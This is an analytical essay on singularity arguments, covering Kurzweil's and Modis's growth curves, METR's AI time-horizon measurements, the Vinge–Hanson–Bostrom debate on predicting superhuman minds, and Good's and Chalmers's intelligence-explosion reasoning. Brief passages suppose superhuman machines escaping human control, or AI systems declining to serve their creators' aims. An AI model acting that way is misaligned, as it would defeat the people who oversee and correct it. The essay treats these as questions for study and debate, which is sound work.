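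Science may have a similar problem. According to Rescher's law, which Sandberg also discusses, the total number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of total investment. Each tenfold increase in investment brings the same number of new first-rate findings, so exponentially rising budgets produce them only at a steady rate. The number of second-rate findings may grow as fast as investment.

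### Modis's objections

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that growth often looks exponential at first, but he expects it to follow an S-shaped curve. The standard equation for such a curve is

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where K is a ceiling. While X is far below K, the bracket hardly changes and X grows exponentially. At half of K growth is at its fastest, and after that it slows as X approaches the ceiling. In 2002 Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity from several sources, and estimated how much complexity each had added from the length of time before the next one. An S-curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up. If so, change is now about as fast as it will ever be.

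Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. His law already accounts for the S-curves. Under it, each method has a ceiling, but another method replaces it, and the series of S-curves adds up to an exponential. This describes the history of computing well, since vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. But the law depends on a successor always arriving in time. In 1975 François Meyer and Jacques Vallée found the same pattern in several other technologies, including the speed of transport, yet airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

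Modis also objected to how Kurzweil used the milestones. People know more about recent history, and recent events seem more important to them, so lists of milestones tend to become crowded near the present. This alone can produce an accelerating curve. If one important event had happened every year, and the chance of a historian listing it were 10 divided by its age in years, the list would contain about 23 events from between 10 and 100 years ago, 23 from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and 23 from between 1,000 and 10,000. The average gap between listed events would fall from 390 years in the oldest period to 39 in the next and 4 in the most recent, although nothing had sped up. A historian using the same method in the year 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500.

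Kurzweil answered by combining 15 lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias, and found a similar trend in them. Modis replied that the lists were not independent. Even 15 independent historians could all favour recent events, so using more lists does not remove the bias.

Other forecasts based on milestones show how flexible the method is. Gerald Hawkins derived a series of "mindsteps" that converges on 2053, but used only five data points. Laurent Nottale and his colleagues studied economic crises and arrived at about 2080. Robert Aunger used changes in how systems control energy and found that the gaps between transitions stopped shrinking a century ago, which would rule out a singularity.

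### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil has made some good forecasts. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. The forecasts that most directly test his law, however, concern the price of computing, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives an exact formula for them. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

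log₁₀S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Around 2023 the formula reaches 10¹⁶, which Kurzweil took to be enough to simulate the functions of a human brain. In 2049 it reaches 10²⁶, his figure for all human brains together.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was wrong. That year Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card, sold for $1,599 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit calculations a second. So $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³, roughly 190 times less than he expected. The shortfall is about 12 times if one counts the much less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use. These shortfalls put the card three to seven years behind his curve. Because the curve doubles about every 11 months, that delay is a large error in quantity, though it might seem respectable for a forecast made 18 years earlier.

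Kurzweil's forecast for AI itself looks better. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often given 2029 as the latest date for AI that can do "everything that any human being can do". That date once sounded outlandish, but some specialists now expect AI to manage a large part of the task sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow things down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

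But AI could not yet do "everything" in November 2026, when it was still clearly weaker at some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 2029 forecast could still come true, and its chances are much better than most people would have thought in 2005.

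If the prediction comes true, that will not show that the law was right. Kurzweil expected cheap machines as powerful as a brain, and these are late. AI companies instead reached today's abilities by spending billions of dollars on data centres. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues also moved a long way, even though it was careful. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in their group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later the whole group expected one in 2027. A date read off a smooth curve should not have needed to move that far.

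Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is even harder to score. He defines the singularity as people multiplying their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI, but there is no agreed way to measure that increase. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings. If none has happened yet, people would need one every seven and a half months from now until 2045.

### METR's time horizons

A better test of the strong claim is a curve that researchers published in advance and kept updating. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written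 as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which P = 1/2. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the results of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many people wrongly take a two-hour horizon to mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, or that it can do half of all two-hour jobs.

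METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but they then began to grow faster. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5.

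The three figures describe the same curve but lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from the horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Trend used | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Date of a one-month horizon (167 working hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 3.6 times | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 6.9 times | 45 hours | September 2027 |
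| Since 2024 | 17 times | about 120 hours | February 2027 |

Both Kurzweil's double exponential and a hyperbola would produce a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, but most of the apparent speed-up became visible after that.

Real forecasters had the same difficulty. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised this to a median guess of 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Soon afterwards, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The seven-month trend would not have reached 12 hours until July. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies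 were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

METR's measurements then became less reliable at longer time horizons. It had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on earlier models.

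The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. No variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope and, with a doubling time of 131 days, would shift the date of any milestone by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the slope.

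Equal steps on the graph also may not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised figures, the horizon grew from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of that rapid growth may reflect how little difficulty increases over this range. This cannot explain the growth over the following nine months, when the horizon rose more than fivefold with Opus 4.5.

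METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. Developers can train models by trial and reward when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to appear, as with choosing a new direction for research.

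A day later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the curve with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's work. Naam extended METR's curve using a general index of benchmark scores, which put the horizon of September's best models at 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the extended curve implied.

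The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and when Naam compared the same models on both scales, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But a gap of 30 times or more is too large for any of the measurement errors described above to explain, and METR itself says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. At 131 days per doubling, a 33-fold gap would take about 22 months to close, and much longer if real work improves as slowly as Naam thinks. Any forecast of when AI will be able to do a researcher's job therefore depends on which of the two curves describes that job.

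## The claim that smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable

The event horizon school's core claim is that smarter minds will bring a future different in kind. In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky based this claim on the observation that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that human brains produced all the progress of that time. The strong claim, that this future is absolutely unpredictable, also depends on the idea that only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman mind could know what it would do.

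### Vinge's argument

Vinge first met the problem as a fiction writer. He wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and once tried a similar story. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's recollection appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI. An author can't have a character explain a brilliant plan that the author hasn't thought of, but can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, or simply report that the plan worked.

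In the 1993 essay, Vinge argued that other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because the world itself has to test each variation. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations even faster to begin a period as different from human history as humans are from the lower animals, in which "our old models must be discarded".

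The essay does not explain in detail why the models would fail, but the reason is fairly clear. Any model of the future contains assumptions about the actors in it. An economist assumes that a skilled worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, and a general assumes that the enemy's best strategist can be in only one place. These assumptions have always held, so forecasters rarely state them. They stop holding once some actors can copy themselves or think a million times faster, and historical data are little help in correcting them because all the data come from a world run by humans.

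How badly the models fail depends on the kind of mind. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running at high speed. At a million times normal speed, it would do a century of thinking in 53 minutes, but it would still think like a human. "Strong superhumanity" would be qualitatively better as well as faster. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would gain any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity. Such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, which he expected to undermine ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging selves.

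These guesses are predictions. Vinge also predicted that superhuman machines would not remain humankind's tools and would communicate at far higher rates than speech allows. Someone who took the strong claim literally could not make any of these predictions.

### The strong claim step by step

Written out as an argument, the strong claim looks like this:

1. Anyone who could predict every decision of a smarter mind could do as well as that mind, simply by making the decisions they predicted.
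2. No human can do as well as a mind smarter than any human.
3. Therefore no human can predict every decision of such a mind.
4. Therefore the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defends the third step as an impossibility result. It argues that people cannot accurately predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the proof, which works by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

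Yudkowsky's illustration was the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess at its level by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that a person could, in theory, predict the moves exactly by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who managed one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The argument therefore holds only for people who have to predict in a reasonable time and without a machine's help.

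Arbital also restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the perfect strategy can draw with any opponent, and can be sure that a superintelligence playing well will never lose.

The fourth step does not follow from the third, because someone who cannot predict every decision may still predict some of them. A player who foresees each of Deep Blue's moves with 95 per cent reliability will still miss at least one move in about seven out of eight 40-move games. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. The third step still describes a real limit, since the few moves that a weaker player misses are often the ones that decide the game. But even a player who misses most of the moves may know how the game will end.

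### Knowing the result without the moves

Yudkowsky later used the same chess example against the strong claim. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, he imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, his guess for either player would be the best move he could find himself. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore does not help him predict the next move, but it does let him predict that Kasparov will win.

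His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. For that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads, but he does not need to know where in the city they start.

Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As people come to believe that a system is more capable in some domain, they become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. Arbital makes the difference precise with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. On every turn, RandomBlue picks its move at random, using the probabilities that a novice would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. If the novice gives one move a 60 per cent chance, another 30 per cent and a third 10 per cent, RandomBlue chooses among them with those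 odds.

The novice now has the same expectations about each program's next move, but very different expectations about the game's outcome. In 40 turns with odds like these, RandomBlue would play the 10 per cent move about four times by chance. The novice should become more hopeful when RandomBlue does this, but more worried when Deep Blue plays a move that seemed unlikely, because Deep Blue must have rated that move above all the others, including the one that looked best. The odds on single moves leave out the novice's knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no such gap, since it could calculate where every move leads.

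The result of a chess game between Deep Blue and a novice is unusually easy to predict. The rules allow only three results, Deep Blue is known to have been built to win, and the novice is a far weaker player. The result was much less certain when Deep Blue played Kasparov. It lost their 1996 match 4–2 and won the 1997 match 3½–2½. Similarly, if several superhuman minds wanted incompatible things, people could know what each of them wanted and still not know which would get it.

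The rules of chess also limit what the program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. A mind acting in the world would have no such boundary. People might correctly predict that it would reach its goal and still have no idea of the side effects, which could matter more to them than the goal.

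### Bostrom's reply

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did, according to Hanson in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about transforming the human condition through technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, accepted that superintelligence might come and that progress might become extremely fast, but doubted that the result would be unpredictable. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking further.

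Bostrom also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can know how present actions will affect it, so there is no reason to try to make it go well. This discouraging consequence does not refute the strong claim, but anyone who believes the claim and also campaigns for safer AI is being inconsistent.

He then predicted that a superintelligence would start to colonise space, in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, economic rationality should make parts of their behaviour predictable. His most ambitious suggestion was that, to predict the distant future, one might only need to work out what the creators of the first superintelligence will value. He reasoned that people will create it, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it wants, and it could then use its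 advanced technology to make the world fit those wants.

Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. Each set of values that influential people might hold would define a track, and events on that track would move towards the state that best satisfied those values. He acknowledged that knowing the track might not reveal much. Someone who knew that the universe would end up containing as much pleasure as possible might still not know how matter would have to be arranged to achieve that, or be able to imagine what the experiences would feel like.

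The hypothesis also depends on the creators making no serious mistake. Bostrom thought a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches was implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one. If people can build such a thing by accident, a forecaster would have to know both the creators' values and how well they had passed them on to the system. The second is a question about human engineering, which people could at least study before the system became smarter than they are.

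### Predicting without knowing the goals

Bostrom's forecast about space depends less on values, because more matter and energy would help with a great many goals. Very different goals tend to call for the same means, which is known as instrumental convergence, so a forecaster can be more confident about a mind's methods than about its aims. Arbital illustrates this with a giant alien machine. Someone who found metal pipes and superconducting cables inside it could work out that the pipes kept their shape and that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

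One exception would be a superintelligence that wanted only to prove one theorem and then switch itself off, since it would have little use for other galaxies. We also can't infer much about a mind's ends from predictions about its means. Two minds might both spend their first year building power stations, one to run hospitals and the other to make park benches. A forecaster who predicted the power stations would have been right about both minds but would have missed the difference that mattered to the people affected.

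People might also infer a goal from a record of results. A spectator who did not know the rules of chess could notice that Deep Blue's games often ended with the opponent's king trapped, and expect the same next time. But several goals can fit the same record and lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. So people can predict some outcomes without knowing what a mind wants, but they usually need to know that to predict how it will treat people.

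### What Vinge gave up

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson attacked a different part of the argument, Vinge's comparison of humans facing superhumans with goldfish facing humans. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot handle abstract ideas at all. Humans can, and groups of humans already understand systems that no single member does. He therefore saw no reason why people could not grasp the general nature of much more capable minds. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, whereas Vinge had described a wall that blocks prediction.

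This argument is a better reply to the claim that the future would be incomprehensible than to the claim that it would be unpredictable. A mathematics student can follow a proof they would never have found, but only after someone else has found it. Similarly, people might understand every invention a superhuman mind explained to them and still not foresee the next one.

Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, though he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, and that the rest might work like an extraordinarily good intuition, unconsciously coordinating vast amounts of information. He was prepared to defend a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable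 than advances of the past". He also agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and thought doing so was a matter of life and death if the change came slowly enough for speculation to help.

Meanwhile, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) looked more closely at the analogy with lower animals and argued that insects do predict people, at the level of detail that matters to an insect. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, and some humans do try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people. By analogy, humans might correctly predict some simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

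The analogy is less comforting than it sounds, because the human behaviour that an insect fails to predict includes the behaviour most likely to kill it. A cockroach's instincts work well in a kitchen until the owner buys poison, which the cockroach could not have predicted from experience.

Still, Finney's insects show that prediction comes in degrees. In *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post from July 1998, Hanson answered someone who thought that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson wrote that there was "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. By September he found it hard to object to Vinge's milder wording, and he saw the remaining disagreement as one about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine.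 Vinge thought that much change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted to see an argument for that.

The milder claim, that the future would become "less understandable", is much easier to believe than the original, but it predicts less. "Less understandable" has no unit, so almost any surprising future would seem to confirm it. Testing it requires specifying the questions and the time span, for example whether forecasts of energy use five years ahead will be less accurate after superhuman AI arrives than before. The answer would depend heavily on how fast a superhuman mind changed the world, because forecasters could revise their estimates every year if the change were slow.

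### The horizon in chaotic systems

Some systems have a prediction horizon with no superhuman mind in them. Sandberg describes a market model by Hamacher in which producers respond to the latest price:

p_{t+1} = D(q_t)

q_{t+1} = S⁻¹(p_{t+1})

Here q_t is the quantity on sale in period t, and D gives the price buyers will pay for it. S gives the price at which producers will supply a quantity, so its inverse, S⁻¹, turns the new price into the next quantity. If pork is expensive this year, for instance, farmers raise more pigs, and next year's price falls. Depending on the shapes of S and D, the market may settle down, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically.

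In the chaotic case, a small error in measuring today's market grows roughly exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and the largest error a forecaster can tolerate is Δ, the forecast remains useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose errors double every season, the first measurement is wrong by 0.1 per cent, and the forecaster can tolerate 10 per cent. The horizon is then between six and seven seasons away. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only ten more.

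Pinball shows how severe this limit can be. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240-million-fold and is as large as a disk.

Hamacher found that a prediction horizon became more likely when the model's settings imitated one product replacing another, which may be relevant to periods of rapid technological change. But the horizon comes from the market's dynamics and would exist even if every buyer and seller were an ordinary person. Sandberg's definition of a prediction horizon covers both rapid change and superhuman intelligence, so readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

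Vinge's horizon depends on who is predicting, since a mind as smart as the one it was trying to predict might see past it. The horizon in a chaotic system is hard for everyone to see past, including a superintelligence, which would also need impossibly exact measurements. Chaos also magnifies small differences in starting conditions, so a pinball that starts slightly to the left soon follows another path entirely. A capable mind pursuing a goal corrects for such differences, which makes the outcome predictable. Yudkowsky's friend still arrives at the airport after starting from the other side of the city.

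### How well forecasters have done

AI has often surprised forecasters, and mathematics is one of the best-documented cases. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for professional forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50 per cent. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in Steinhardt's next contest, and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

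A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on risks to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. Language models did much better than expected on the MATH benchmark and on two tests of knowledge and reading.

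Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the best scores that year:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI considered the forecasts good overall, except on Cybench. It described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the result stood at 66.3 per cent, and later raised that result to 72.6 per cent. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped to run the following year's survey, wrote that forecasters for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, underestimated AI companies' revenue growth, and overestimated public attention to AI.

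The improvement may partly reflect easier questions. The survey looked about a year ahead and the tournament up to three, and errors in an estimated growth rate build up over time, as they did in forecasts of METR's time horizons. Mathematics in 2026 may also have been harder to foresee than in 2025, if Altman is right that hardly any expert expected what models achieved, but his remark is an impression rather than a record of forecasts.

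None of these misses is strong evidence that a superhuman mind would make the future completely unpredictable. The forecasters were mainly trying to judge how quickly human researchers and companies would improve their models, and people misjudged the pace of human projects long before AI. The benchmark errors were also mostly in the same direction. A forecaster whose estimates are always too low can learn to raise them, which would be impossible if the results were unrelated to anything people knew.

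The FrontierMath forecast is slight evidence against the strong claim. Few of the respondents could have solved many of the problems, and none could have written out the models' answers in advance, yet their median forecast of the score was off by less than one percentage point. Similarly, a novice cannot name Deep Blue's next move but knows who will win. The evidence is only slight because the test had a fixed set of questions and an agreed way of scoring them, and the world after superintelligence would have neither.

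Forecasters may also improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems in 2026 were roughly as accurate as superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. Vinge's argument concerns what unaided humans can foresee, so people with AI forecasters might see somewhat further. They would have to decide how far to trust predictions they could not check for themselves.

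## The claim that intelligence can improve itself in a runaway loop

The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so if technology can produce minds smarter than any existing human, each can improve the other. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky imagined people with brain-computer links and bet that they would use their increased intelligence to design the next generation of links. The strong claim is that this loop becomes self-sustaining, like a nuclear chain reaction, and continues until it produces superintelligence. The speed of transistors rather than neurons would then set the pace of progress, though progress would not necessarily follow a smooth exponential curve.

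### Good's argument and a missing step

Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Many quotations stop there, but the fuller passage on Bookmate adds a condition to the last claim, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

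A machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers argues that this can't be true of the first ultraintelligent machine if humans design it. As a better designer than humans, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans can design. Since it is itself a human design, it is no more intelligent than the best one humans can design. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

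Good was too confident when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument works only if being a better designer means being able to design better machines. A machine might instead outdo human engineers by producing the same designs in a week rather than a year, which would speed up progress without producing a more intelligent successor. Even if every machine could design a better one, the size of each improvement would still be unknown, and the improvements might soon become too small to notice.

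### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which step they rejected. His version has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence, absent defeaters.

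Chalmers calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification, and uses the labels AI, AI+ and AI++ for the three levels of machine intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the think tank IEET, complained that Chalmers had left all three labels undefined in a talk, but the 2010 paper defines them. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

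"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. These limits are generous, but the argument needs them. Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence is already rising and would eventually reach the same level. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. Three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

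A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop. The definition is deliberately narrower than "anything that prevents superintelligence", because that would make the argument true by definition. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation. Governments might ban the research, for example, or AI systems might realise that creating successors was not in their interests. When he raised the idea of a ban at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would probably not impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop the technology first.

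Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with brain emulation. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that even if intelligence had evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still look back and see that evolution had produced them. Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

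He supports the extension premise with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning does seem to be extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers of today's leading models, which come from machine learning, have done both for years, so the extension premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

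Good's argument depends on the amplification premise. Suppose the first smarter-than-human system exceeds its creator by a factor of δ (delta), and every later system exceeds its own creator by at least the same factor. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. This continued growth assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

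If the proportionality thesis fails, the series of improvements may end quickly. Chalmers considers gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, which would level off at about 21 per cent above the starting level. He finds this less likely than proportionate gains, because small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. His example is Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence for the thesis, because Turing did not design a mind more intelligent than his own, which is the kind of design the thesis is about. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise finds the growth assumptions poorly supported and Chalmers's defence insufficient.

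A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much Good's argument depends on this assumption by applying the argument to education. A superteacher would be someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers can teach other teachers, so a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupils' brains ultimately limits what any teacher can achieve. Unlike teachers, AI designers can give their "pupil" a bigger brain, but this does not guarantee proportionate gains.

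### McDermott's objection from computational complexity

The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that no method can be extended without limit. He made the point precise using computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A computer can solve any problem in the class P in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which is written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

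One NP-complete problem is to decide whether a delivery van can visit a given list of towns within a given distance. Suppose the best program needs 2ⁿ steps for n towns. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more towns in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If intelligence were the ability to solve such problems exactly, enormous improvements in hardware would barely increase it.

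McDermott's formal definition of an extendible method required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size rising at each step. If P ≠ NP, no method can meet this requirement indefinitely.

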